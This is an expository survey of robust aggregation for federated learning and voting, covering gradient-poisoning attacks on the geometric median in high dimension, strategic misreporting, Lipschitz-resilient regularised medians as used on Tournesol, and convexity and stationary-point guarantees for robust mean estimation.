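*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that attackers with limited influence on each training step can still determine where training stops. The paper studies linear and logistic regression, which predict a label $y$ from a feature vector $x$ through the product $w\cdot x$. The training set contains $H$ honest examples and $P$ poisoned ones. In each step, the server computes one gradient per example and follows the geometric median of these gradients.

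In linear regression the gradient on one example is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$. An attacker can therefore produce any gradient $g$ by submitting the features $x=g$ with the label $y=w\cdot g-1$. Under plain averaging, one such example can make any chosen model the minimiser of the loss.

To attack the geometric median, the attackers choose a target model $U$, draw feature vectors that look like honest ones and label each with $y=U\cdot x$, so that every poisoned gradient is zero at $U$. If the honest gradients at $U$, each scaled to length one, add up to a vector no longer than $P$, then by the condition on pulls the median gradient is also zero at $U$, and training that reaches $U$ stops there.

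High dimension makes this easy. An honest gradient is a multiple of $x$, so it points along a random feature vector, and in $d$ dimensions a random unit vector has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along any fixed line. The scaled gradients of $H$ honest examples therefore add up to something of order $H/\sqrt d$ instead of $H$. Hoang proves that if the distribution of honest features is the same in every direction, and if

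$$d\ge1024,\qquad H\ge 6272\,d\ln d,\qquad d\ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2},$$

then for any target $U$ the attackers can make $U$ a stationary point with probability at least $1-2/d$. The last condition is the same as $P\ge13H/\sqrt d$. The theorem also covers the clipped mean, which shortens long vectors to a fixed length before averaging them.

This doesn't contradict the bounds on the median. When $U$ is far from the true model, individual honest gradients are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as long as their mean, so zero lies well within the distance that the bounds allow.

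With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, the last condition holds for models with at least about 1.7 million parameters. The constant is conservative. In linear regression without noise, the average of the scaled honest gradients has length about $0.8/\sqrt d$, which puts the threshold closer to 6,400 parameters when examples far outnumber parameters. However, at 1.7 million parameters the second condition requires about 150 billion honest examples. A variant of the theorem covers smaller data sets if $P\ge728\sqrt{H\ln d}$.

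The theorem shows that a bad stopping point exists, but not that training reaches it. It also assumes that attackers choose the features as well as the labels. Hoang estimates that attacks which only flip labels are $\sqrt d$ times weaker. In federated learning, each participant averages over many examples before sending its gradient, which reduces noise and makes the attack harder. The theorem doesn't cover models that have trained locally for many steps. Hoang's remedy is to train on fewer features. In experiments on synthetic data and on images of digits and clothing, this made the model less vulnerable to attack but also limited what it could express.

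### Estimators whose error does not grow with dimension

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from measuring disagreement among the honest models by distance, which adds up the variance in all directions. Some rules depend only on $\sigma^2$, the variance of the honest models in the single direction where it is largest. One such rule searches for the $n-f$ submitted vectors whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, and returns their mean.

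Its guarantee follows from a fact about subsets. If a group has variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then leaving out a fraction $\eta$ of it moves its mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\eta/(1-\eta)}$. The selected group has a largest variance no greater than that of the honest group, and the two groups share at least $n-2f$ of their $n-f$ vectors. Going from one mean to the mean of the shared vectors and then to the other mean gives

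$$\lVert\text{output}-\text{honest mean}\rVert\le2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} .$$

The guarantee doesn't depend explicitly on the number of parameters, but $\sigma$ can grow with it. Ninety honest models vary along only 89 directions, so all their spread is concentrated in those directions. With $N$ honest models, $d$ parameters and independent noise, $\sigma$ is about $s(1+\sqrt{d/N})$, which is $106\,s$ for $N=90$ and a million parameters. With 10% hostile participants, the guarantee is then $75\,s$, not much better than the $112\,s$ that attackers can achieve against the geometric median. With a hundred million honest participants, it would be $0.8\,s$. These estimators need bounded variance in every direction and at least about as many honest vectors as parameters. Training on individual examples may meet the second requirement, but a few hundred institutions jointly training a neural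 network can't.

The rule limits the effect of poisoning when its assumptions hold. In Hoang's linear-regression setting with standard normal features, the largest directional variance of the honest gradients at $U$ is twice the squared length of their mean. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and honest examples far outnumber parameters, the rule's output differs from the true gradient by at most about 29% of the true gradient's length, so the attack can't bring the output to zero. Hoang's suggestion that defence in high dimension might be hopeless under any reasonable aggregation rule is therefore too pessimistic for this case.

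The exact search is as impractical as MinMax-MEB because it checks every group of $n-f$ vectors. Faster methods find the direction of greatest variance, discard or down-weight the vectors that lie far along it, and repeat until the variance is acceptably small. Their guarantees have a similar form with larger constants, but the server has to know roughly how much variance is normal or how many participants are hostile.

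### Participants with a preferred result

A participant may misreport without malice, as when a hospital in a federation wants the shared model to suit its own patients. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can bring the result closer to its preferred vector by reporting a different one. For single numbers, the median of an odd number of reports is strategyproof, because a participant can change it only by moving its report to the other side of the median, which pushes the result away from the participant's preference. With an even number of reports, taking the midpoint of the two middle ones is not strategyproof. If two participants prefer 0 and 1, the first can report −1 and move the result from 0.5 to 0.

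In two dimensions, a participant can bring the geometric median closer to their preferred point by misreporting it, even when there are only three participants. In a counterexample from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one participant reports a point so far to the right that its pull on the median is always horizontal. Another reports (0,0), and the third prefers (0,2). Three unit pulls balance only when they are 120 degrees apart, so if the third participant honestly reports (0,2), the median is at about (0.58,1), which is 1.15 from that preference. If they report (0,3) instead, the median moves to about (0.87,1.5), and the distance falls to 1.

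Here the participant gains a factor of 1.15, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed factor limits the gain in general. To see why, suppose the number $V$ of other participants is large. Let $g$ be their median and $A$ the matrix of second derivatives of their average distance at $g$. At a point $z$ near $g$, the others' pulls add up to about $-V A(z-g)$, so one participant can hold the median at any point where $\lVert A(z-g)\rVert\le1/V$, and these points form an ellipsoid.

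Suppose that the participant prefers a point $t$ outside the ellipsoid and reports it honestly. The median then settles at a point $z$ where $t-z$ has the same direction as $v=A(z-g)$. The direction perpendicular to the surface at $z$ is that of $Av$, which generally differs from $v$, so another point of the ellipsoid is closer to $t$. But the whole ellipsoid lies on one side of the tangent plane at $z$, so no report can reduce the distance by more than a factor of $1/\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $v$ and $Av$. The worst case over all $v$ is

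$$\max_v\frac{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert Av\rVert}{v^{\top}Av}=\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt\Lambda},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $A$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this equality in two dimensions and give looser bounds in higher ones, but the Kantorovich inequality, a classical result on positive definite matrices, extends it to every dimension. The factor is 1 when the others' votes are equally spread in all directions, 1.25 for $\Lambda=4$ and about 5 for $\Lambda=100$. It grows without limit as the votes become concentrated along a line.

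Their theorem applies when participants' vectors are drawn independently from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. With enough participants, the gain exceeds this factor by at most an arbitrarily small amount, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The total distance has a kink at each vote, and in fewer than five dimensions votes may lie too close to the median for the proof to work. In a two-dimensional simulation with 500,000 normally distributed votes and 5,000 strategic ones, the gain also rose as the distribution became more elongated.

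These factors are relative, and the ellipsoid shrinks as $1/V$. A participant whose preference lies far outside it can hardly improve its position, and a large factor requires a preferred point in a very specific place close to $g$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry more about a feedback effect. The best misreport lies closer to the line or plane along which the others already disagree, so strategic reporting makes the distribution of votes more elongated, which increases the incentive to misreport.

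The paper proposes the skewed geometric median as a countermeasure. It multiplies every vector by a positive definite matrix $\Sigma$, takes the geometric median and transforms the result back, which can weaken pulls along the directions of greatest disagreement. Participants' preferences may also be skewed, so that a participant measures its dissatisfaction by $\lVert S(z-t)\rVert$, where the matrix $S$ gives more weight to what the participant cares about. The ratio $\Lambda$ in the limit is then computed from $S^{-1}A_\Sigma S^{-1}$ instead of $A$, where $A_\Sigma$ is the matrix of second derivatives for the skewed distances. The incentive to misreport disappears for large $V$ when $A_\Sigma$ is proportional to $S^2$. (The paper prints $S^{1/2}$, but its general formula and its worked example both lead to $S^2$.) Nobody has shown that a suitable $\Sigma$ always exists or how to compute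 it, and one matrix can't suit participants who care about different things.

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for individuals, though not for groups. It can also violate a constraint that every input satisfies. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different item, the coordinate-wise median allocates nothing to any item, whereas the geometric median gives each item a third of the budget.

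### Influence in proportion to weight

The guarantees for medians depend on an honest majority. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study voting on a huge number of items, where an honest majority is often missing. Some items receive scores only from malicious voters, who can then set the median to any value they want. The paper therefore requires that removing any one voter change each result by at most a constant $L$, a property it calls Lipschitz resilience. Neither the mean nor the median has this property.

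Bonnet-Weill and colleagues extend the definition to weighted inputs in general spaces. A rule is Lipschitz resilient if replacing inputs of total weight $w$ moves the output by at most $Lw$, whatever the old and new inputs are and whether or not they form a minority. The quadratically regularised median has this property. For weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and a fixed anchor point $x_0$, it is

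$$\arg\min_y\; J(y),\qquad J(y)=\frac1L\lVert y-x_0\rVert^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\lVert y-x_i\rVert .$$

The proof uses strong convexity. The distances are convex, and the squared term curves upwards equally in all directions, so at any distance $D$ from its minimiser, $J$ exceeds its minimum by at least $D^2/L$. Now replace some inputs $x_i$, of total weight $w$, by $x_i'$. Let $J'$ be the new objective, $p$ and $p'$ the old and new minimisers, and $D$ the distance between them. Then

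$$J(p')-J(p)\ge\frac{D^2}{L},\qquad J'(p)-J'(p')\ge\frac{D^2}{L}.$$

When these inequalities are added, the anchor term and all unchanged inputs cancel. Each replaced input contributes

$$\lambda_i\big(\lVert p'-x_i\rVert-\lVert p-x_i\rVert+\lVert p-x_i'\rVert-\lVert p'-x_i'\rVert\big)\le2\lambda_iD$$

by the triangle inequality. Therefore $2D^2/L\le2wD$, and $D\le Lw$.

The drawback of this rule is that its output depends on the anchor $x_0$. The anchor pulls with a force of $2\lVert y-x_0\rVert/L$, which grows with distance, while all the inputs together pull with a force of at most 1. The output therefore never lies more than $L/2$ from $x_0$. If everybody submits the same vector, the rule returns that vector when it lies within $L/2$ of the anchor, and otherwise returns the point at distance $L/2$ from the anchor in the vector's direction. The rule is also not translation equivariant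 unless the anchor moves with the inputs. In federated learning, the server could use the current shared model as the anchor. Each round would then change the model by at most $L/2$, but hostile influence could accumulate over rounds.

In the voting version, each voter has a weight of 1, so the total weight grows with the number of voters and the output can move farther from the anchor as more people vote. Allouah and colleagues build another rule that removes the anchor's effect once enough people vote. It clips scores to an interval around the regularised median, widens the interval as voters join, and averages the clipped scores. If all scores lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and at least $8\Delta/L$ people vote, it returns the exact mean. A smaller $L$ gives more protection but requires more voters. For $\Delta=1$ and $L=0.1$, the minimum is 80.

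### Scoring videos on Tournesol

Tournesol, an open-source platform where volunteers judge which YouTube videos should be recommended more widely, uses these rules. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform's scoring system, which has run since September 2023. By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had contributed more than 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos. The system turns each user's comparisons into scores, puts all users on a common scale and combines their scores for each video.

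In the last step, Tournesol replaces the regularised median with a regularised quantile, anchored at 0 with $L=0.1$. It uses the 20% quantile, which favours videos that nearly everyone rates well over videos that split the community. Adding a user with full voting rights changes a video's combined score by at most 0.1. The site displays a score $x$ as $100x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, so the displayed score changes by at most just under 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100. This limit applies only to the last step, because users also affect one another through the common scale.

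Proportional influence offers little protection if an attacker can gain weight by opening more accounts. Tournesol therefore bases voting rights on trust, which users obtain through an email address from a vetted domain or through vouches from other users. Untrusted accounts receive small voting rights, and the system caps the total voting rights granted in excess of trust at 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who rated the video. If only untrusted accounts rate a video, they can move its combined score by at most 0.2, or about 20 displayed points, however many accounts there are.

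### From points to probability distributions

A participant that is unsure of its parameters may submit a probability distribution over them instead of a single vector. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues adapt the regularised median to this case using Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance, and $W_2$ the smallest root-mean-square distance. The Wasserstein barycentre, the usual counterpart of the mean, breaks down under a single hostile distribution, even with the entropy terms often added to smooth it.

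Their first rule minimises $W_2^2(\nu_0,\mu)/L+\sum_i\lambda_iW_1(\nu_i,\mu)$ over distributions $\mu$, where $\nu_0$ is the anchor and the $\nu_i$ are the submissions. For a sufficiently regular anchor, this objective rises above its minimum at least in proportion to $D^6$ rather than $D^2$. The same proof limits the influence of a group with weight $w$ to a multiple of $w^{1/5}$, which is a much weaker guarantee for small groups. The bound allows a group with 1% of the weight about 40% of the influence it allows a group with all of it.

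The second rule restores proportionality. It represents each distribution by the map that transports the anchor onto it with the smallest average squared distance, and compares distributions by the distance between their maps. These maps belong to a space with Euclidean geometry, so the original argument applies and the limit is again $Lw$. The distance between maps is never smaller than $W_2$, so the limit holds for $W_2$ as well. The anchor still pulls on the result, but it now also determines how the rule measures distance between submissions.

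## When the weighted median problem is convex and when it is only nearly so

The bounds on hostile influence apply to the exact geometric median, which a server must find by searching for the point with the smallest total distance. The search is reliable when the objective is convex, meaning that between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. Any point of a convex function that is lowest in its neighbourhood is also lowest overall.

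The geometric median problem is convex when the weights are fixed and non-negative. This is true even for neural networks, whose training loss is not convex, because the server doesn't evaluate that loss when it combines models. The submitted models are fixed by then, and only the candidate $z$ varies.

### Convexity and uniqueness

Let $f(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i\lVert z-w_i\rVert$ with fixed positive weights that add up to 1. For any points $x$ and $y$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1, the triangle inequality gives

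$$\lVert(1-t)x+ty-w_i\rVert\le(1-t)\lVert x-w_i\rVert+t\lVert y-w_i\rVert .$$

Multiplying by $\alpha_i$ and summing over all models gives $f((1-t)x+ty)\le(1-t)f(x)+tf(y)$, so $f$ is convex. The proof needs non-negative weights because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. *When Is Heterogeneous Distance-Decay Facility Location Tractable?* (2026) uses the same argument to place a facility among customers whose benefit falls linearly with distance. A customer of importance $c_i$ whose benefit reaches zero at distance $R_i$ gets the weight $c_i/R_i$.

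For Euclidean distance, the inequality is an equality only if $x-w_i$ and $y-w_i$ point in the same direction or one of them is zero. In either case, $w_i$ lies on the line through $x$ and $y$. If the models don't all lie on one line, at least one $w_i$ makes the inequality strict, so $f$ is strictly convex. The minimiser is then unique, because the midpoint between two minimisers would have a lower value than either.

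If all the models lie on one line, the problem reduces to finding the weighted median of single numbers, which may not be unique. With two different models of equal weight, the median is never unique, because every point between them has the same total distance to the two models.

Unequal weights don't change the nature of the problem, because a model with weight 3 has the same effect as three copies with weight 1. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (2016) uses such copies to extend its algorithm from the unweighted to the weighted problem.

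### Curvature and kinks

Along a straight line, each distance has a simple shape. Let $s$ be the position on the line, $c_i$ the position closest to $w_i$, and $h_i$ the distance from $w_i$ to the line. The distance to $w_i$ and its second derivative are

$$\sqrt{h_i^2+(s-c_i)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{h_i^2}{\big(h_i^2+(s-c_i)^2\big)^{3/2}} .$$

The graph of the distance along the line is a V with its tip at the model if the model is on the line, and otherwise a rounded bowl that straightens out on both sides.

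The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, combines all directions. Write $d_i=\lVert z-w_i\rVert$ and let $e_i$ be the unit vector from $z$ to $w_i$. Away from the submitted models,

$$\nabla^2f(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\alpha_i}{d_i}\big(I-e_ie_i^{\top}\big).$$

Each model contributes curvature $\alpha_i/d_i$ in directions perpendicular to the line from $z$ to the model, and none along that line.

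The objective is therefore not strongly convex, since strong convexity requires the curvature to stay above some fixed positive number everywhere. At a large distance $R$ from all models, the curvature is at most about $1/R$, and in the direction of the models it falls as fast as $1/R^3$. The regularised median avoids this problem by adding a squared distance to the anchor, which contributes the same curvature everywhere.

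The curvature has no upper limit either, because the term $\alpha_j/d_j$ grows without bound close to a submitted model $w_j$. At $w_j$ itself the objective has a kink, where the slope along any line through $w_j$ jumps by $2\alpha_j$. If the minimum lies at such a kink, the objective usually rises linearly around it, so the slope doesn't shrink as a search approaches.

Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, smooth the kinks in the objective by replacing each distance $d_i$ with $\sqrt{d_i^2+\delta^2}$. This raises the objective by at most $\delta$ and limits its curvature to $1/\delta$. The smoothed objective is strongly convex only on bounded regions because, like the original, it becomes almost straight far from the models. Their description of it as strongly convex therefore needs that restriction.

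In high dimension, the objective has nearly the same curvature in every direction around the median, because each model's distance term has zero curvature in only one of the $d$ directions. If ten models lie at equal distances from the median and at equal angles to one another, as is roughly the case when they differ by independent noise, the curvature in the directions they span is 8/9 of the curvature in all other directions.

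### How fast the objective grows

A numerical method usually guarantees that its result has almost the lowest possible value. The server also needs to know how far that result is from the median. Minsker and Strawn answer this for equal weights with a quadratic growth condition. Let $v$ be the models' average squared distance from their best-fitting line, which is zero only if they all lie on one line. Let $m_p$ be the average of the $p$-th power of their distances from their mean. For any point $z$ at distance $D$ from the median $m$,

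$$f(z)-f(m)\;\ge\;\frac{v\,D^2}{2b^2(D+b)},\qquad b=\frac{20m_1^3+6m_1m_2+m_3}{v}.$$

The length of the gradient at $z$ is at least this bound divided by $D$. The server can therefore stop once the gradient is sufficiently small, because $z$ must then be close to the median.

The quadratic form is right, but the constant is very cautious. Minsker and Strawn consider the four points $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, whose median is the origin. On the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, the average distance is

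$$f(x,0)=1+\frac{x^2}{2\big(\sqrt{1+x^2}+1\big)},$$

which is about $1+x^2/4$ near the origin. The theorem has $v=1/2$ and $b=54$ here, so it guarantees growth of only about $0.0000016\,x^2$, some 157,000 times less. For points spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, both the guaranteed and the actual growth shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, and experiments in the paper confirm this rate. The effect is one of scale. If one measures both distance and growth relative to the radius, the valley is no flatter in high dimension.

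An attacker can make this guarantee useless because the constant $b$ depends on the cubes of all distances, including those of hostile models. A single hostile model at a large distance $T$ makes $b$ grow like $T^3$, and the guaranteed growth near the median then falls like $1/T^9$. The median hardly moves, but a server that relies on the stopping rule may never stop.

The valley itself doesn't flatten. Suppose that the honest models lie within $r$ of some point, that attackers control a share $a$ of the participants, and that $C$ is the deviation constant. On the segment from $m$ to $z$, no honest model is farther away than $D+(1+C)r$. Let $v_H$ be the honest models' average squared distance from their own best-fitting line. Their contribution to the curvature along the segment is then at least $(1-a)v_H/(D+(1+C)r)^3$, and hostile models can only add curvature. The slope at $m$ is not negative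 in any direction, so integrating twice gives

$$f(z)-f(m)\;\ge\;\frac{(1-a)\,v_H\,D^2}{2\big(D+(1+C)r\big)^3}.$$

For the four points above, the formula guarantees growth of at least $x^2/32$ near the origin, one eighth of the actual growth. It implies that any point with a nearly optimal objective value is close to the exact median, wherever the hostile models are. The server can't use the formula as a stopping rule because it doesn't know which models are honest.

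### Why some rules give up convexity

Suppose a rule combines models by minimising the sum of a penalty on each model's distance from the result. If the penalty is increasing and convex, its slope never decreases, so a remote model pulls the result at least as hard as a nearby one. The geometric median is the mildest case because its pull is the same at every distance. Such a rule can ignore remote models only if the penalty levels off, which makes it non-convex.

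Statisticians use such penalties in some M-estimators, which choose parameters by minimising a sum of penalties over the data. *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators* (2019) notes that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the global optimum of a general non-convex problem. Non-convex versions of the weighted median therefore must be judged case by case.

### Negative weights

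A negative weight pushes the result away from a point. Facility planners use negative weights for sites such as landfills, which people want far away. *The obnoxious facilities planar p-median problem* (2020) cites a 1991 paper by Drezner and Wesolowsky on the Weber problem with some negative weights, and *Tropical Fermat--Weber Problems over Non-Finite Data and their Inverse Formulations* (2026) cites a 1991 paper by Plastria on attraction and repulsion. Data shares are never negative, so negative weights don't occur in ordinary federated learning, but they could if a server tried to steer away from a model it considers poisoned.

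The function $g(z)=|z|-0.5\,|z-1|$ has slope −0.5 to the left of 0, 1.5 between 0 and 1, and 0.5 to the right of 1. The slope falls at 1, so the function is not convex. For instance, $g(1)=1$ is greater than 0.5, the average of $g(0)=-0.5$ and $g(2)=1.5$. Yet its only minimum is at 0, and descent reaches it from any starting point.

If one positive weight $\alpha_j$ exceeds the sum of the absolute values of all other weights, moving towards $w_j$ always lowers the objective, because the other terms together can't rise as fast as the weighted distance to $w_j$ falls. So $w_j$ is the only minimum. Without a dominant weight, false minima can appear. The function $|z|+|z-2|-|z-1|$ has equally good minima at 0 and 2, with a peak at 1 between them. If the weight of the point 0 rises to 1.1, the minimum at 2 becomes a false one, with a value of 1.2 compared with 1 at the true minimum.

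### The median of the distances

Another median-based rule picks the point whose median distance to the models is smallest. For an odd number of models, this point is the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of them. The rule ignores all models outside the ball.

The centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of the models has a deviation constant of at most 2 for any hostile minority, whereas the geometric median's constant grows without limit as the hostile fraction approaches one half. If all honest models lie within $r$ of $p$, the median distance at $p$ is at most $r$, so the smallest ball has a radius of at most $r$. Because this ball contains more than half of the models, at least one of them is honest. The centre is within $r$ of that model and therefore within $2r$ of $p$.

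But the guarantee covers only the global minimum. For models at 0, 1 and 10, the median distance has its lowest value, 0.5, at $z=0.5$. It has another local minimum of 4.5 at $z=5.5$, halfway between 1 and 10. Descent reaches the global minimum only if it starts to the left of 5. If an attacker sent the model at 10, they can also move the other minimum, since sending a model at $T$ instead puts it at $(1+T)/2$. The ordinary median of the three models is 1, which is the only minimum of its objective.

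### Weights chosen together with the point

The auto-weighted geometric median, AutoGM, lets the optimisation choose the weights. As Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) describe it in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\lVert z-w_i\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$$

over both $z$ and $\alpha$, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The algorithm alternates between finding the weighted median for the current weights and finding the best weights for the current point. Each of these steps is a convex problem, but the joint problem is not, because it multiplies one unknown by another. Li and colleagues note that the method's original proposal came with only an empirical evaluation.

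The effect of $\lambda$ becomes clear after minimising over the weights. Fix $z$, let $\bar d$ be the average of the distances $d_i$, and let $G(z)$ be the lowest value that any permitted weights achieve. Equal weights are permitted and give $\bar d+\lambda/(2n)$, so $G(z)$ is no higher than that. For a lower bound, allow negative weights as well. The best weights are then

$$\alpha_i=\frac1n-\frac{d_i-\bar d}{\lambda},$$

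and substituting them into the objective gives

$$\bar d+\frac{\lambda}{2n}-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2\;\le\;G(z)\;\le\;\bar d+\frac{\lambda}{2n}.$$

The upper bound is the ordinary geometric median objective plus a constant, so it is convex. The gap between the bounds is small if $\lambda$ is large or if the models are all about equally far from $z$. If no two models are more than $\Delta$ apart, their distances from any $z$ differ by at most $\Delta$, and the gap is at most $n\Delta^2/(8\lambda)$ everywhere.

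$G$ can be close to a convex function without being convex. If the models lie on a line, every $d_i$ changes linearly as $z$ moves along it between neighbouring models. On each such segment, $G$ is the minimum of a family of linear functions, so it is concave however large $\lambda$ is. If the models don't lie on one line, a large enough $\lambda$ makes $G$ convex on any bounded region, because the curvature of the average distance then outweighs the correction.

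For models at 0, 1 and 10 and $\lambda=6$, the function has a local minimum at each model. Its value is 1.96 at 0 and 1, rises slightly to 2 between them, and is 3 at 10. More generally, any model farther than $\lambda$ from all the others is a local minimum with value $\lambda/2$, because near it the best choice is to put all the weight on that model. A hostile sender can therefore create a false minimum for any $\lambda$ by sending a model far enough from the others. To keep $G$ close to a convex function, the server has to limit $\Delta$, for example by clipping remote models before it starts.

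A small $\lambda$ is worse, because it can hand the global minimum to the attackers. Suppose that honest models are at least $\lambda$ apart and two colluders submit the same vector, also at least $\lambda$ from every honest model. At an honest model the value is $\lambda/2$. At the colluders' vector it is $\lambda/4$, because they can share the weight and halve the penalty. No other point does better. Since the weights add up to 1,

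$$\sum_i\alpha_id_i=\frac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j(d_i+d_j),$$

and $d_i+d_j\ge\lambda$ for any two different vectors, so spreading weight over different vectors costs at least as much in distance as it saves in penalty. Two participants can thus control the exact minimiser, however many honest participants there are. To rule out this attack, $\lambda$ has to exceed the distance between honest models, which grows with $\sqrt d$ when they differ by independent noise.

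The alternating algorithm may avoid the bad minimum. If it starts with equal weights, its first step returns the ordinary geometric median, which lies near the honest models. A small $\lambda$ then gives weight only to models near that point. In this case, the server is better off with a local search than with the exact solution.

### Three meanings of "nearly convex"

When $\lambda$ is large, the auto-weighted objective is nearly convex, meaning it stays within some small $\varepsilon$ of a convex function. It therefore makes sense to minimise the convex function instead, since its minimiser is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best point. For the auto-weighted median, the bounds guarantee an even smaller loss, with the ordinary geometric median coming within $n\Delta^2/(8\lambda)$ of the lowest possible value. When this number is small, optimising the weights barely improves the objective.

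Descent on an objective that is close to a convex function can still get stuck far from the global minimum. The function $|z|+0.01\sin(1000z)$ never differs from $|z|$ by more than 0.01, but its ripples have slopes of up to 10, and every ripple contains a local minimum. Descent from $z=50$ would stop near 50.

"Nearly convex" can also mean that a function has a single valley, as $|z|-0.5\,|z-1|$ does. The usual formal version is quasi-convexity, which requires the set of points below any given level to be convex. Descent then can't end in a separate, worse valley, but it may stall where the slope is zero, so a single valley justifies descent only if the slope is zero nowhere except at the minimum. For example, $z^3$ on the interval from −1 to 1 is quasi-convex, but its slope is zero at 0 and its minimum is at −1.

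A third meaning is that every stationary point, where no small permitted step lowers the objective to first order, has a nearly optimal value. This property directly justifies local descent, because descent methods typically guarantee only that they approach a stationary point. The function may still have many local minima. In practice the property must also hold for approximately stationary points, because an algorithm stops after finitely many steps. According to *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators*, Loh and Wainwright proved a result of this type in 2015, showing that under mild conditions every stationary point of certain non-convex regression objectives lies close to the true parameters.

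### A non-convex problem without bad stopping points

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) proves the third property for a problem with adversarial data. An attacker has replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $N$ samples $x_i$, and the goal is to find weights $q_i$ whose weighted mean $\mu_q$ is close to the true mean. To find them, the researchers minimize the largest variance of the weighted samples in any direction. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed $1/((1-2\varepsilon)N)$. This is a continuous version of the search for the group of vectors with the smallest directional variance.

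The objective is not convex. If $\Sigma_q$ is the covariance matrix under weights $q$, mixing two sets of weights gives

$$\Sigma_{(1-t)q+tp}=(1-t)\Sigma_q+t\Sigma_p+t(1-t)(\mu_q-\mu_p)(\mu_q-\mu_p)^{\top}.$$

The last term is the extra spread between the two means. In one dimension it makes the variance a concave function of the weights.

Nevertheless, Cheng and colleagues show that every stationary point gives an accurate estimate. They assume that the honest samples come from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, that $\varepsilon$ is small, and that $N$ is at least about $d/\varepsilon^2$. The weighted mean at any stationary point then has error at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, regardless of dimension.

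The proof shows that any bad set of weights can be improved in an obvious way. Suppose the weighted mean is off by a large distance $\rho$.

- The variance in some direction $u$ then exceeds 1 by at least a multiple of $\rho^2/\varepsilon$. Honest samples can't account for this excess, so the hostile ones must.
- The cap limits the total weight of the hostile samples to about $2\varepsilon$. At least one hostile sample with positive weight therefore lies at a distance of order $\rho/\varepsilon$ from the true mean along $u$.
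- The cap also leaves at least $\varepsilon N$ honest samples with room for more weight, and at least one of them lies close to the true mean along $u$.
- Moving a little weight from that hostile sample to that honest one lowers the variance, so the weights were not stationary.

The cap makes this objective safer than the auto-weighted median. It forces the weights to cover almost all samples, so a few colluders can't attract all the weight by submitting identical vectors.

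The same paper proves that approximately stationary points are good and that descent reaches one in a polynomial number of steps. The second proof uses weak convexity, meaning that the objective becomes convex when a large enough multiple of the squared length of $q$ is added to it. Weak convexity does not imply that the point descent reaches is good, so the first proof is still needed.

Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Sparse Estimation via Non-Convex Optimization*, extend the approach to means with only $k$ non-zero coordinates, which requires roughly $k^2\log d$ samples instead of $d$. They compare a bad set of weights with equal weights on the honest samples. Along the segment from the bad weights to the equal ones, the extra term in the mixing formula is negligible, so the objective behaves like a convex function and falls. It may not behave this way between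 other pairs of points.

### The limit at one third

*Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) determines what fraction $\varepsilon$ of hostile samples this property can withstand. The paper assumes only that the honest samples have bounded variance in every direction, and it caps each weight at $1/((1-\varepsilon)n)$. If $\varepsilon<1/3$, the largest variance at any stationary point is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^2/(1-3\varepsilon)^2$ times the global minimum, and this bound cannot be improved. If $\varepsilon\ge 1/3$, local minima can be arbitrarily bad.

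A one-dimensional example shows why one third is the limit. Suppose the honest samples are near 0, the hostile ones are at $T$, and the hostile samples have as much weight as the cap allows, a total of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=1/3$ this total is one half, so the weighted mean is at $T/2$, equally far from both groups, and shifting weight between them doesn't lower the variance to first order. With more hostile samples, the mean is closer to $T$, and the honest samples look like the outliers. With fewer, the mean is closer to 0, and descent removes the hostile samples.

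Starting from equal weights avoids this problem, because the mean then lies on the side of any honest majority. Zhu and colleagues prove that descent with a carefully chosen starting point and step size works for every $\varepsilon<1/2$, with a ratio of $2(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

| Hostile share | Ratio at any stationary point | Ratio with a careful start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.65 | 2.81 |
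| 20% | 4 | 4.44 |
| 30% | 49 | 8.75 |
| 40% | no bound | 30 |

For robust linear regression, the corresponding objective can have arbitrarily bad stationary points even when the hostile share is tiny, so plain gradient descent might stop at bad weights. Zhu and colleagues replace the gradient with a generalised quasi-gradient, which is a direction $g(q)$ such that, for all permitted $p$ and $q$, if $\langle g(q),q-p\rangle\le0$, then the objective at $q$ is at most $C$ times the objective at $p$. With $C=1$, such a direction exists only for quasi-convex functions. With a larger $C$, one also exists for regression, and algorithms that follow it find nearly optimal weights.

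### Learned aggregation weights

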